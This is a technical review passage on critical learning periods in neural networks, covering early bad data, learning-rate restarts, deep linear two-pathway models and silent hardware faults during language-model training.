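Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar idea more directly. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 700 epochs with some of the labels wrong or some of the pictures missing, and then for 800 epochs on the full, correct dataset. To measure how useful the early features were, they took each network after the first 700 epochs, froze everything except its last layer and trained that layer on the correct data. When the resulting classifier was right only about 30% of the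 time, the early features were nearly useless, and the fully retrained network ended up almost as good as one trained on the correct data from the start. When it was right about 60% of the time, the fully retrained network was markedly worse. It seems that a network keeps early features that are good enough to reuse, even if better ones exist, and replaces useless ones.

The harm done by early bad data can depend on how strongly the data is corrupted. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, by Stanisław Pawlak, compared noise, blur and pixelation. Long training on noisy images did the most harm when the corruption was moderate, but the least when it was extreme. Extremely noisy images probably contain too little information for the network to learn anything harmful from them. Pawlak also tested 17 kinds of corruption at moderate strength. Changes in brightness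 or colour did not measurably reduce accuracy, fog and motion blur reduced it by less than two percentage points, and pixelation and heavy compression reduced it by more than two.

### Fisher information and the end of the critical period

Achille and colleagues explain the timing with Fisher information, which measures how much each weight matters to a network's output. If a weight changes by a small amount δ, the network's output changes by roughly

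change in output ≈ F × δ²,

where F is the weight's Fisher information. For a change of 0.1, a weight with F = 4 alters the output by 0.04, but a weight with F = 0.01 alters it by only 0.0001, so the network could do without that weight. The total over all the weights is easier to calculate than the separate values:

total F = average of ‖gradient of log p(y | x)‖².

Here x is a picture, p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to label y, and y is sampled from those probabilities.

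During normal training, the total information rose steeply at first and then fell as accuracy levelled off. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same times. In an undamaged network, most of the information was in the middle layers, which process medium-sized details, but blur shifted it to the upper layers. Much of it moved back if the sharp pictures came early enough, but the distribution hardly changed if they came late. On this account, the critical period ends when the network can no longer redistribute its information.

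The match in timing is suggestive, but it is a correlation. Something else that changes during training, most obviously the learning rate, could shape both curves. Critical periods also occur in linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze mathematically without starting from Fisher information.

### Other bad starts

Early training can affect the final result even when the pictures are good. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, varied when they used weight decay, which normally helps a network handle pictures it has not trained on. Using it for all 200 epochs gave an error rate of 5%. Leaving it out for the first 50 epochs raised this to 7%, but stopping it after about 100 epochs made no measurable difference. The weights still moved when weight decay started late, so the network was not stuck. Timing mattered much less for data augmentation,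 which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a way, missing from the earlier studies, to identify the epoch at which these sensitive periods occur, so that engineers can save computing power.

A network can also start with too few examples. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a network on half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures until it had learned them, and then on all of them. Engineers call this a warm start and would like it to work because retraining from scratch whenever new data arrive is expensive. The warm-started network classified 51.7% of new pictures correctly, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on all the data from the beginning. With the Adam optimizer, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. A few epochs on half the data were enough to do harm. Logistic regression, a simpler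 method with no hidden layers, suffered no significant loss.

Random labels can do far more damage. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) gave every training picture a random class, trained networks until they had memorised these labels, and then switched to the true labels. The table shows the final accuracy of an 18-layer network on new CIFAR-10 pictures.

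| Method of training on the true labels | Ordinary start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Momentum makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier steps. Any one of the three additions removed most of the harm, and combining two of them made the result almost independent of the starting weights. Under plain gradient descent, a network that had memorised random labels moved its weights only a short way to fit the true labels. With the additions, the weights moved much further from their starting point.

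This helps to explain why Achille's swapped class names were harmless. All the cats still shared a label, so the network could learn what cats have in common, whereas random labels force it to memorise the pictures one by one. Achille's networks also trained with weight decay, which Liu's results suggest would have reduced any harm.

Networks with a bad start usually fit their training data perfectly. Both networks in the top row of the table got 100% of their training pictures right, and Ash and Adams saw the same with their warm starts. An engineer who checked only the training score would have missed the harm, but a test on new pictures would have revealed it.

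### Restarting the learning rate

The learning rate in Achille's main experiment shrank by 3% every epoch, including the blurred ones. The first sharp epoch therefore began at

starting rate × 0.97^N.

After 60 epochs of training on blurred pictures, the learning rate is down to 16% of its starting value, and after 100 it is down to 5%. The undamaged network was trained on its first sharp pictures at the full learning rate.

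Pawlak repeated the experiment with an 18-layer network and reset the learning rate to its original value when he switched to sharp pictures. The gap almost closed. He did the same with networks that had first trained on only 1,000 of the 50,000 training pictures. Without the reset, starting with so few pictures did more harm than starting with blurred ones, but with the reset the gap disappeared. The higher the reset learning rate, the better the network recovered.

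To rule out the falling learning rate as the cause, Achille and colleagues kept the rate constant. They still found a critical period, though a longer one. But the constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment. A critical period can therefore occur without a falling rate, but a network might still recover if it were trained at a high learning rate.

Other researchers have obtained similar results with partial data. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, reduced the gap substantially by raising the learning rate tenfold in the second stage. They suggest that early training makes a network ignore irrelevant variation in the pictures. This variation normally adds noise to the weight updates, which helps the network explore and avoid poor solutions. A network that ignores the variation explores less, but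 a higher learning rate amplifies the noise that remains.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, found that the size of the weights matters as well. For optimisers such as Adam, they define

effective learning rate = learning rate / size of the weights.

A training step of a given length changes a network less if its weights are large, and weights tend to grow during training. When Lyle and colleagues raised the learning rate again and also stopped the weights from growing, networks first trained on 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10 became as accurate as networks trained on the full dataset from the start. Raising the rate alone worked less well. In reinforcement learning, high rates sometimes made training unstable.

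The harm in these experiments is therefore permanent only in a limited sense. Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of additional training could overcome the effects of blur during the critical period, but all their additional training used small steps. Their networks met Badde and colleagues' condition for a sensitive period in people, which is that a return to normal input does not restore normal function. But returning a network to normal involves restoring both the data and the size of the steps, and they restored only the data. The remaining evidence for irreversible harm is the small gap that blur left after Pawlak's restart.

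A restart may just erase what the network had learned and let it begin again, rather than repair it. Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of pictures per step), and some closed the gap. But those networks took about as long to train as new ones, and their final weights bore little relation to their weights after the first stage. If Pawlak's restarts work this way, they show that a network with a bad start can do about as well as a blank one, given enough good data. His networks had 160 clean epochs after the restart, the length of a full training run. Someone who discovers bad data late in an expensive run may not be able to afford that much more training.

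A gentler method keeps some of the early learning. Before the second stage, Ash and Adams shrank all the weights and added a little noise:

new weight = λ × old weight + small random number,

with λ between 0 and 1. This closed the gap, and the network still learned faster than one that started from scratch.

### Damage to only some classes

Blurring every picture lowers the network's overall accuracy, which makes the harm easy to find. Pawlak also ran experiments in which only some of the ten classes had degraded pictures in the first stage. Overall accuracy could then stay high, because nearly all the extra mistakes involved the degraded classes. The network confused these classes with similar-looking ones and also assigned pictures from clean classes to them. It did not start to confuse the clean classes with one another.

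An average can easily hide this. For example, if a network is right on 95% of the pictures in each of ten classes, and its accuracy on one class falls to 75%, its overall accuracy falls only to 93%. With a thousand classes, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.02 points. The defect is untested for anyone who looks only at the overall score, but scoring each class separately would reveal it immediately.

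Pawlak concludes that restarts are less effective against this kind of damage. However, his published comparison sets networks with degraded classes against networks without them, so it does not measure how much a restart would help. He also warns that large steps change the whole network, which may be undesirable when most of what it has learned is sound.

### First languages that a network loses

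Language researchers have also long studied critical periods. People who start a second language after childhood seldom master it completely. Adults who stop using their first language rarely forget it, but young children can lose theirs. The cause may be a biological change in the maturing brain, or learning one language well may itself make a system harder to change. Networks do not mature biologically, so researchers can use them to test whether learning alone can produce these effects.

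In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues trained two small language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Some copies learned German or Finnish first and English afterwards, and others learned English mixed with the other language from the start. Unlike people, the models that started English late became as good at it as those that started early, or slightly better. Also unlike people, they forgot their first language rapidly once training on it stopped, even after eight times as much training on it.

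The researchers then built a critical period in. When the second language began, they added a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the first:

loss = loss on the second language + λ × penalty.

They used Fisher information to estimate which weights mattered, and penalised changes to those weights. With a large penalty (a high λ), the models kept their first language but learned the second badly, as adults tend to. This did not happen without the penalty, possibly because each model began its second language with a new optimiser. If that also reset the learning rate, it gave the models the kind of restart that removes most of the harm in image networks.

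Results for speech models were similar. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained one such model, HuBERT, on recordings of parents talking to small children. They switched languages at ten different points and tested whether the model could tell apart sounds such as those in "dig" and "dog". Starting the second language later generally left the model as good or better at it. Longer training on the first language led to more forgetting, the reverse of what happens in people. Starting with another language did do some harm, since none of these models matched one trained only on the second language. The harm was greatest when training on the first language had been brief, so a critical period that ends with age does not seem to explain it.

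Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, looked for traces of a lost language in speech-recognition networks, as psychologists have done in people adopted from abroad as children. Some adults adopted from Korea remember no Korean but relearn its sounds unusually fast. Plantinga and colleagues trained networks on one language, then switched them abruptly to another. They kept the learning rate from falling so that a lower rate could not preserve the early learning. In the main example, the network learned German and then French. Its accuracy in German soon fell to what it could achieve by guessing without the audio. In French, it predicted the next piece of a word with 93.6% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a network trained only on French.

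The German-then-French and French-only networks were almost equally good at French, but in the first, the layers nearest the audio input still processed German speech slightly more like a German network's. When both networks then trained on German, the German-then-French network needed 14.3% fewer steps to reach 70% accuracy (95% confidence interval 12.3 to 16.2%). It also needed fewer steps than a network that had started with English, so having learned just any earlier language does not fully explain the advantage. Exchanging the lowest layers between the German-then-French and French-only networks shrank the advantage more than exchanging any other layers.

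Plantinga and colleagues describe this as a critical-period effect that arises from learning alone. The early experience did leave a lasting trace, but they did not test whether the same exposure to German would have left a weaker one if it had come later. They varied only how long the first language lasted, and for most language pairs the trace was strongest after a moderate amount of training. The trace also helped the network rather than harming it. So none of the three language studies found a critical period for damage that the researchers had not built in. Achille's image networks remain the best example of one that nobody designed, although it depends heavily on the learning rate.

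### Whether the harm is delayed

Lasting harm is much better established in these experiments than delayed harm. A network trained only on blurred pictures, or on a small part of the data, almost certainly does worse than an undamaged network on new sharp pictures from the first test. It then improves but stops short of the undamaged network, so the gap g starts large and shrinks without reaching zero. This partial recovery resembles that of the children whose early deficits narrowed and differs from the pattern in Goldman's monkeys, which did well at first.

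The closest thing to a delayed pattern comes from networks that have to keep learning new tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a network on five classes of pictures, then on ten, and so on up to 100. At every stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. At first the old network did better, because its earlier learning helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. By then, many of its units were almost inactive. In another experiment, networks learned to distinguish one pair of classes after another. They reached up to 88% accuracy on the early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

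The gap in the first experiment opened late, but it need not be a delayed defect, because every stage of training may have added to the loss of plasticity. There is no evidence that the first five classes caused damage that appeared 35 classes later. To show that, the researchers would have to change only the first stage. Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss of plasticity by continually resetting a few little-used units to new random values, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that it is less of a problem when the tasks change gradually. But Berariu and colleagues found that moving smoothly from partial to full data still left a gap, so gradual change does not remove the effect of every bad start.

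Plantinga's networks come closer to a latent defect in one way, because two networks had nearly the same score and the effect of their different training histories showed only when they had to learn something else. But this effect was an advantage, and it did not develop late. It was already present in the lowest layers before the relearning began, though the earlier score had not revealed it.

The same design would work for damage. An experimenter could blur the early pictures, restart the learning rate, and train the network until it matched an undamaged one on new pictures in each class. Both networks would then learn a further task that depends on fine detail. If the damaged network learned it more slowly or less well, the early blur would have left a latent defect. Examining the layers before the new task would help show whether the defect was already there.

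## A mathematical model of how early damage lasts

The effect of early damage is easiest to calculate in a deep linear network, where each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Ordinary networks also apply a non-linear step between layers, such as setting negative values to zero. Without that step, extra layers don't let a network compute anything new, because several multiplications in a row amount to one. But the extra layers do change how the network learns, since the gradient for each weight depends on the weights in the other layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, derived the learning curves of such networks, which have long plateaus followed by rapid improvement, as in non-linear networks.

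In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) used these networks to find out what a critical period requires. In an ordinary network, a critical period could come from a falling learning rate or from units that stop responding. Their linear networks had a constant learning rate and no units that could stop responding, but early disturbances still had lasting effects.

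### Two pathways that share one signal

Kleinman and colleagues take their first model from *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022). The network has two pathways, which they compare to a pair of eyes. Both pathways receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs together.

In the simplest case, each pathway has two layers with a single weight in each, a and b. The pathway multiplies its input by u = a × b, which is its strength. If the correct output is s times the input, the two strengths must add up to s, and the loss is half the square of the error, s − u1 − u2. With very small training steps, the weights of pathway 1 change at the rates

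da/dt = b × (s − u1 − u2) and db/dt = a × (s − u1 − u2).

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and a² and b² are both equal to u1. The strength of the pathway therefore grows at the rate

du1/dt = (a² + b²) × (s − u1 − u2) = 2 × u1 × (s − u1 − u2).

The equation for pathway 2 is the same with u2 in place of the first u1. Both pathways grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio u1/u2 stays constant while both are learning. This rate is proportional to the remaining error and falls to zero when the sum reaches s. The pathways compete because whatever one learns reduces the error that the other could learn from.

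### Blocking one pathway

Suppose s = 1 and both pathways start at 0.01. A block stops pathway 2's weights from changing for a while, so pathway 1 gets ahead. The ratio between the two pathways when the block ends is permanent. The last column of the table shows how long pathway 2 would take to reach 0.9 if we removed pathway 1 after training and then trained the network further.

| Block on pathway 2 | Final u1 | Final u2 | Sum | Time for pathway 2 to reach 0.9 alone |
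|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Until u1 = 0.02 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Until u1 = 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 1 | 3.3 |

The sum reaches 1 in every row, so the final loss is zero and no test of the complete networks can tell the three apart. Removing pathway 1 reveals the damage, because the undamaged network still produces half the correct output, while the network in the last row produces about 1%.

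This defect is untested rather than delayed, because the imbalance exists as soon as the block ends and nothing later in training makes the ratio worse. The gap in pathway 2's strength grows from about 0.01 at the end of the short block to 0.167 at the end of training. But at the earlier point even the undamaged pathway has a strength of only 0.02, so a test of strength could not show a large gap.

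The longer block in the table also ends later, so the table does not separate the length of the damage from its timing. Below are results for the same network with a block that always lasts one unit of time but starts at different points.

| Start of block | Share of the signal already learned | Final u2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.49 |

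The same block does less harm the later in training it occurs, and almost none once the network has learned the signal. This is because hardly any error is left for pathway 1 to learn from while pathway 2 is blocked, not because the weights have become less able to change. Unlike in the experiments, damage in this model does the most harm at the very start. Blur harmed image networks most some way into training, and kittens are most sensitive a few weeks after birth.

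Whether a late block is harmless also depends on whether the blocked pathway still delivers its output. In the simulations by Kleinman and colleagues, it stops learning but still delivers its output, which a stitched eye cannot do. Suppose instead that pathway 2 falls silent after both pathways have reached 0.5. Pathway 1 then grows to 1, making up the loss. When pathway 2 returns, the sum is 1.5, and both pathways shrink in proportion until they reach 0.667 and 0.333. This is the same imbalance that the short early block leaves in the first table. Silence from the start until pathway 1 reaches 1 leaves pathway 2 at only about 0.01. Early damage is therefore still much more severe, but the network never reaches an age at which silence is safe, whereas kittens do at about three months.

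### Many features at once

A real task contains many features of different strengths, and the pathways compete separately for each one. They learn strong features first. A single pathway that starts at 0.01 takes 2.3 units of time to learn half of a feature with s = 1, but only 1.3 units if s = 2. The period of vulnerability therefore ends sooner for stronger features.

Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this in a network with four layers in each pathway and 100 units per layer, which learned to link eight objects to their properties. They blocked one pathway for 150 epochs. When the block began at the start of training, the other pathway learned every feature. When it began at epoch 400, it affected only the four weakest features, which the network had not yet learned. A block from epoch 750 had a negligible effect. Networks with non-linear steps gave similar results, although in one version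 the block at epoch 400 also slightly affected features that were already partly learned.

The model also reproduces an animal experiment by R. W. Guillery, who closed one eye and damaged a small part of the other. The closed eye later took over only the part of the visual field that the open eye could no longer serve. Kleinman and colleagues likewise blocked one pathway for 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from the other. The blocked pathway then learned only that feature. This is good evidence for competition, because a pathway that had lost the ability to learn would not have learned even that feature.

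Competition explains less about damage to both eyes. In the model, if a block stops both pathways for the same time, neither gets ahead, and each still ends at 0.5. This fits the finding that kittens suffer less when both eyes are closed than when only one is. But people born with cataracts in both eyes are much worse at seeing global motion than people born with a cataract in one. Their acuity also remains vulnerable for years after it has reached the adult level, whereas in the model a block doesn't harm a feature that both pathways have fully learned.

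### The effect of depth

With more than two layers, the ratio between the pathways no longer stays fixed, and the leader pulls further ahead. If each pathway has D layers with equal weights, its strength grows at the rate

du1/dt = D × u1^(2 − 2/D) × (s − u1 − u2).

For D = 2, the exponent is 1 and the equation is the same as the earlier one. For D = 4, the exponent is 1.5, so a pathway that is twice as strong grows 2.8 times as fast. Shi and colleagues showed that small random differences in the starting weights are then enough for one pathway to take over most of a feature, even without damage. Which pathway takes over is random unless one is blocked, which decides the outcome in advance.

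The next table gives the final strength of pathway 2 when both pathways start at 0.01 and s = 1. In the middle column, the block lasts until pathway 1 has doubled to 0.02. In the right-hand column, it lasts 0.36 units of time, which is how long that doubling takes with two layers.

| Layers | Same head start | Same length of block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

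A head start of the same size matters far more in a deeper network, but a deeper network also takes longer to develop one from small weights. In this model, the difference between deeper and shallower networks is modest for blocks of equal length. It was much larger in the simulations by Kleinman and colleagues, which used networks of up to 13 layers and mostly larger starting weights.

### Damage that lowers accuracy

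The two-pathway model always learns to give the right output, so it shows a lasting imbalance between its pathways but no lasting loss of ability. It therefore cannot explain why networks that start on blurred pictures end up less accurate. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) makes a related criticism, attributing these critical periods to manufactured defects in one half of a network for which the other half compensates. This is a fair description of the two-pathway model.

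In the second model that Kleinman and colleagues studied, the early disturbance does reduce accuracy, and it affects the whole network. The task is matrix completion, which means filling in the gaps in a table, such as one of people's film ratings. The network was trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries in a table built from only five independent patterns. Many tables agree with the known entries, and the network has to find the simple one. A deep linear network that starts from small weights tends to find it, because it learns one strong pattern after another and adds no more than it needs.

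The researchers first trained the network on a different table, with ten patterns, and then for 30,000 epochs on the right one. If they switched tables before the network had learned many of the ten patterns, the network still found the simple table. If they switched later, it kept surplus patterns that fitted the known entries but gave wrong values for the missing ones. Starting with a table of only two patterns did no harm. Starting with ten patterns also did no harm when the network saw 3,000 or more entries, because the extra data ruled out the wrong solutions.

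The harm increased with the number of layers. Networks with one layer were unaffected, but only because they cannot fill in missing entries whatever their early training. Similarly, in experiments on image networks, blur did more harm to networks with more layers, and a warm start did no significant harm to logistic regression. However, Kleinman and colleagues varied how long the first task lasted, not when a disturbance of fixed length began. Their matrix experiments therefore show lasting harm from a bad start, but not when a critical period closes.

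*A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) proposes another solvable model, in which one network learns from another's answers and a disrupted stage of training comes before the normal one. The preliminary results also show critical periods.

### Two pathways in a non-linear network

An earlier set of experiments shows both kinds of harm in ordinary, non-linear networks. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, fed the left and right halves of each CIFAR-10 picture into separate pathways. They blurred the right half for the first part of training and then trained on sharp halves for another 180 epochs. To find out which half a unit near the output relied on, they measured how much its activity varied when they changed only the left half (L) or only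 the right half (R), and calculated

preference = (L − R) / (L + R).

A unit that uses only the left half scores 1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. Units in normal networks clustered around 0. In networks that had a long enough period of blur, units responded almost only to the left half, even after 180 epochs with both halves sharp. Accuracy fell much less, because the network could classify most pictures from the left half alone, so accuracy was a poor measure of the change.

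The harm was larger in a task that needed both inputs. A network had to recognise actions from two frames of a video, but for part of its training the frames came from different videos. When this happened early, final accuracy fell by up to 20%, because the network had not learned to use the motion between frames. A network that first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of one frame with help from the other was much less sensitive to the same disturbance. This supports the idea of competition, because the network reconstructs better if it keeps using both inputs.

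In the same paper, linear networks with a disabled input eventually discarded the poor solution they had learned early on, but non-linear networks did not. The linear model can therefore explain how an imbalance begins, but it may understate how much ability a non-linear network loses.

### Why the simple model cannot explain restarts

In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, raising the learning rate after a bad start almost closed the gap. In the equations above, the learning rate only sets the speed. Doubling it lets both pathways reach the same final strengths in half the time. Once the strengths sum to 1, the error is zero and learning stops, so a higher rate cannot turn 0.989 and 0.011 into 0.5 and 0.5.

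Real training moves in finite steps, but the ratio of the two strengths in the two-layer example still doesn't change. With learning rate η and error e, one step multiplies every weight by 1 + ηe, so both strengths grow by the same factor, (1 + ηe)².

Finite steps do matter in deeper networks, as Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*. Their explanation depends on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around a solution. Training can settle at a solution only if

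learning rate < 2 / sharpness.

With larger steps, it overshoots from one side to the other. For two pathways with four layers each, the sharpness is

4 × (u1^1.5 + u2^1.5).

If one pathway carries the whole signal and s = 1, the sharpness is 4 and the learning rate must stay below 0.5. If the pathways share the signal equally, the sharpness is 2.83 and the limit rises to 0.71. At a learning rate between 0.5 and 0.71, the network cannot settle on the one-pathway solution. Kim and Lee found that one pathway first takes the lead as usual, and overshooting then moves part of its signal to the other pathway until the solution is flat enough to be stable. With two layers the exponent is 1, so the sharpness is the same however the pathways divide the signal.

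In the four-layer network whose weaker pathway ended at 0.06, the limit is about 0.54. Raising the learning rate slightly above that should start to even out the pathways, but too large a step can push the strong pathway's weights past zero and stop the process. Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in a small non-linear network, though they used a high learning rate from the start rather than raising it after damage.

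The simple model also leaves out noise. Berariu and colleagues explained restarts by proposing that a higher learning rate amplifies the noise in the updates, and this explanation could hold even when the steps are too small to cause overshooting. Measuring sharpness before and after a restart would help tell the two explanations apart, but Pawlak reported only accuracy.

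## Hardware and optimiser faults injected into language-model training

Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip returns a wrong number during training but raises no error. Researchers study it by training on machines known to be faulty, or by deliberately changing numbers on a healthy machine, which they call fault injection. Either way, they can compare the result with a matched clean run.

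### From one wrong number to the weights

A computer stores each number as a string of bits. Some of the bits form the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and others form the fraction, which sets its digits. Flipping a bit in the fraction changes the number slightly, but flipping one in the exponent can multiply or divide it by an enormous factor. When Altenbernd flipped one bit position at a time in the matrix multiplications of a small language model, only flips in the exponent measurably changed the loss.

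A wrong number can reach the weights in four stages.

1. In the forward pass, the network computes its output layer by layer. An error in one layer enters everything that later layers compute from it, including the loss.
2. In the backward pass, the program works back from the loss to find the gradient for each weight. An error in the forward pass distorts these gradients, and an error in the backward pass corrupts them directly.
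3. In a large run, many chips process different examples and average their gradients. One chip's error then reaches every copy of the network, though averaging over N chips divides it by N.
4. The optimiser adds the averaged gradient to its running averages and uses them to change the weights.

The program then discards the intermediate results. Only the weights, the optimiser state and any running averages inside the network can carry the fault into the next step.

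### One corrupted gradient in Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradients and v for their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, it computes

new m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × gradient,

new v = β × old v + (1 − β) × gradient²,

change in weight = −learning rate × m / √v.

The decay β sets how long v remembers, and common values lie between 0.95 and 0.999. Suppose that the squared gradients of one weight normally average 1, so v is also about 1, and that one corrupted gradient is 1,000. With β = 0.999 and no other safeguard, v jumps to

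0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000² ≈ 1,001.

An ordinary gradient now moves the weight only 1/√1,001, or about 3%, as far as it should. After k more clean steps,

v = 1 + 1,000 × 0.999^k.

Updates remain more than 10% too small while 1/√v is below 0.9, which means while v is above 1.235. This lasts for

k = ln(1,000 / 0.235) / −ln(0.999) ≈ 8,350 steps.

With β = 0.95, v jumps much higher but falls back much sooner. The last column of the table gives the total shortfall over all later updates.

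| Decay β | v just after the fault | Size of the next updates | Steps with updates over 10% too small | Learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,001 | 3.2% of normal | about 8,350 | about 5,600 normal steps |
| 0.95 | 50,001 | 0.4% of normal | about 240 | about 180 normal steps |

The corrupted gradient also raises m to about 100, which pushes the weight in a wrong direction until m decays. With β = 0.999, this moves the weight by a total of about 32 times the learning rate over the next few dozen steps. Later updates are far too small to correct the error quickly. One such weight has little effect in a network with billions, but a fault early in the backward pass can corrupt the gradients of many weights at once.

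### What clipping changes

Most language-model runs clip the gradients before Adam uses them. The program calculates the norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared gradients. If the norm exceeds a threshold, the program multiplies every gradient by

threshold / norm.

In a network of a million weights whose squared gradients average 1, the gradient norm is normally 1,000. If the clipping threshold is also 1,000, one corrupted gradient of 1,000 raises the norm to about 1,414, and clipping shrinks that gradient only to 707. With β = 0.999, v then rises to about 501 instead of 1,001, and the period of small updates shortens from about 8,350 steps to 7,660. Clipping therefore does little against a moderate error in a single gradient.

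Clipping helps far more against huge errors, because it keeps the gradient norm from exceeding the threshold. In Altenbernd's experiments, some faults raised the norm from about 2 to as much as 10^19. Squaring numbers of that size can make v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, infinite. Adam's update is then zero, and the weight stops changing. This happened in a run without clipping, and the model stopped learning altogether. With clipping, the same kind of fault caused repeated spikes in the loss, but training continued.

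Clipping can also waste a training step. One very large gradient makes the multiplier so small that it shrinks the correct gradients almost to zero, and if the norm overflows to infinity, the multiplier is exactly zero. Adam then updates all the weights using only the average of earlier gradients stored in m.

### Faults that show many steps later

Yi He (2023), in *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*, ran more than 2.9 million fault-injection experiments, mostly on image networks but also on a translation model. Each run flipped a single bit in a simulated chip for one clock cycle. In 82 to 90% of the runs, depending on the network, the fault did not significantly affect the final accuracy. Some of the other runs soon produced infinities or invalid numbers, which are easy to notice.

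The remaining runs lost accuracy without producing an error message. In one pattern, training accuracy fell for 10 to 100 steps and then stayed low. It was still low after twice the normal amount of training, except in the translation model. This pattern occurred only with optimisers that, like Adam, divide by a history of gradients. It resembles the worked example, in which m pushes a weight off course for a few dozen steps and a large v then keeps it from returning. With a decay of 0.9999, which some data centres use, full recovery could take millions of steps.

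In another pattern, accuracy on the training pictures looked normal but accuracy on new pictures fell. The fault had corrupted a running average in the network's normalisation layers, which keep signals at a suitable scale. Those layers use this average only during testing.

In all the late-developing cases, the optimiser or a normalisation layer contained an abnormally large value within two steps of the fault. Although accuracy fell later, these are untested defects, because checking those values would have revealed them almost at once.

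### Training on machines that are really faulty

Fault injection depends on assumptions about the errors that faulty hardware makes. The February 2025 experiments in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* avoided these assumptions by using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The researchers paired each one with a healthy machine and ran the same training program on both. The software made the calculations exactly repeatable, so any difference between their results came from the hardware.

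The errors often came in bursts, and one machine made none in the first 450 steps of its pretraining run. When the researchers reset the weights to the healthy machine's values after every step, so that errors could not build up, the largest disturbance to the gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's normal size. Without the resets, the pretraining losses stayed nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's weights.

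Networks trained on most of the faulty machines drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors thousands of times as often as others. The researchers concluded that the errors only start the drift, and that the shape of the loss then makes the two networks diverge.

They also fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The answers differed from the healthy machine's model no more than those of a model trained on a healthy machine with the examples in a different order. On one reading-comprehension task, however, the loss spiked on three machines. Two of the models recovered, but the third model's loss spiked near the end of training, and its final accuracy was zero, compared with 90.8% on the healthy machine.

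Mistral-7B was undamaged when fine-tuning began on the faulty machines, and the faults occurred during fine-tuning, so these spikes were not pretraining damage that surfaced later. The researchers did not test for a latent defect, which would have required fine-tuning the models they had pretrained on faulty machines.

### Normal loss but worse results

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, studied permanent defects, which can cause errors repeatedly. They simulated defects in the circuits of an Nvidia H100 chip and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong numbers. They then reproduced such patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models, always on one of 16 chips.

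The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the loss (lower is better). It was 28.54 without faults and varied by up to 1% between clean runs. Between 57 and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the model and number format, finished within that 1%. Defects active in at most one step in a hundred did not detectably change perplexity. When the defect was active at every step, the median run in one number format still finished at a normal 28.58, but one run in twenty finished at 192 or worse.

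How often the harm stayed silent depended on the number format. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| Number format | Finished with perplexity changed by over 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, longer exponent) | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.5% | 41.9% |

In some runs the loss stayed close to a clean run's while the weights drifted away from it. Tyagi and colleagues tested the larger model on choosing missing words in children's stories and on working out what pronouns refer to. Models from runs that had drifted, or had spiked and recovered, scored lower than clean models on both tasks, even though their perplexity was nearly normal. This is the most direct sign in these experiments of a defect that perplexity can miss. How serious it is depends on how much scores vary between clean runs, because two models with equal perplexity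 can differ on such tasks anyway.

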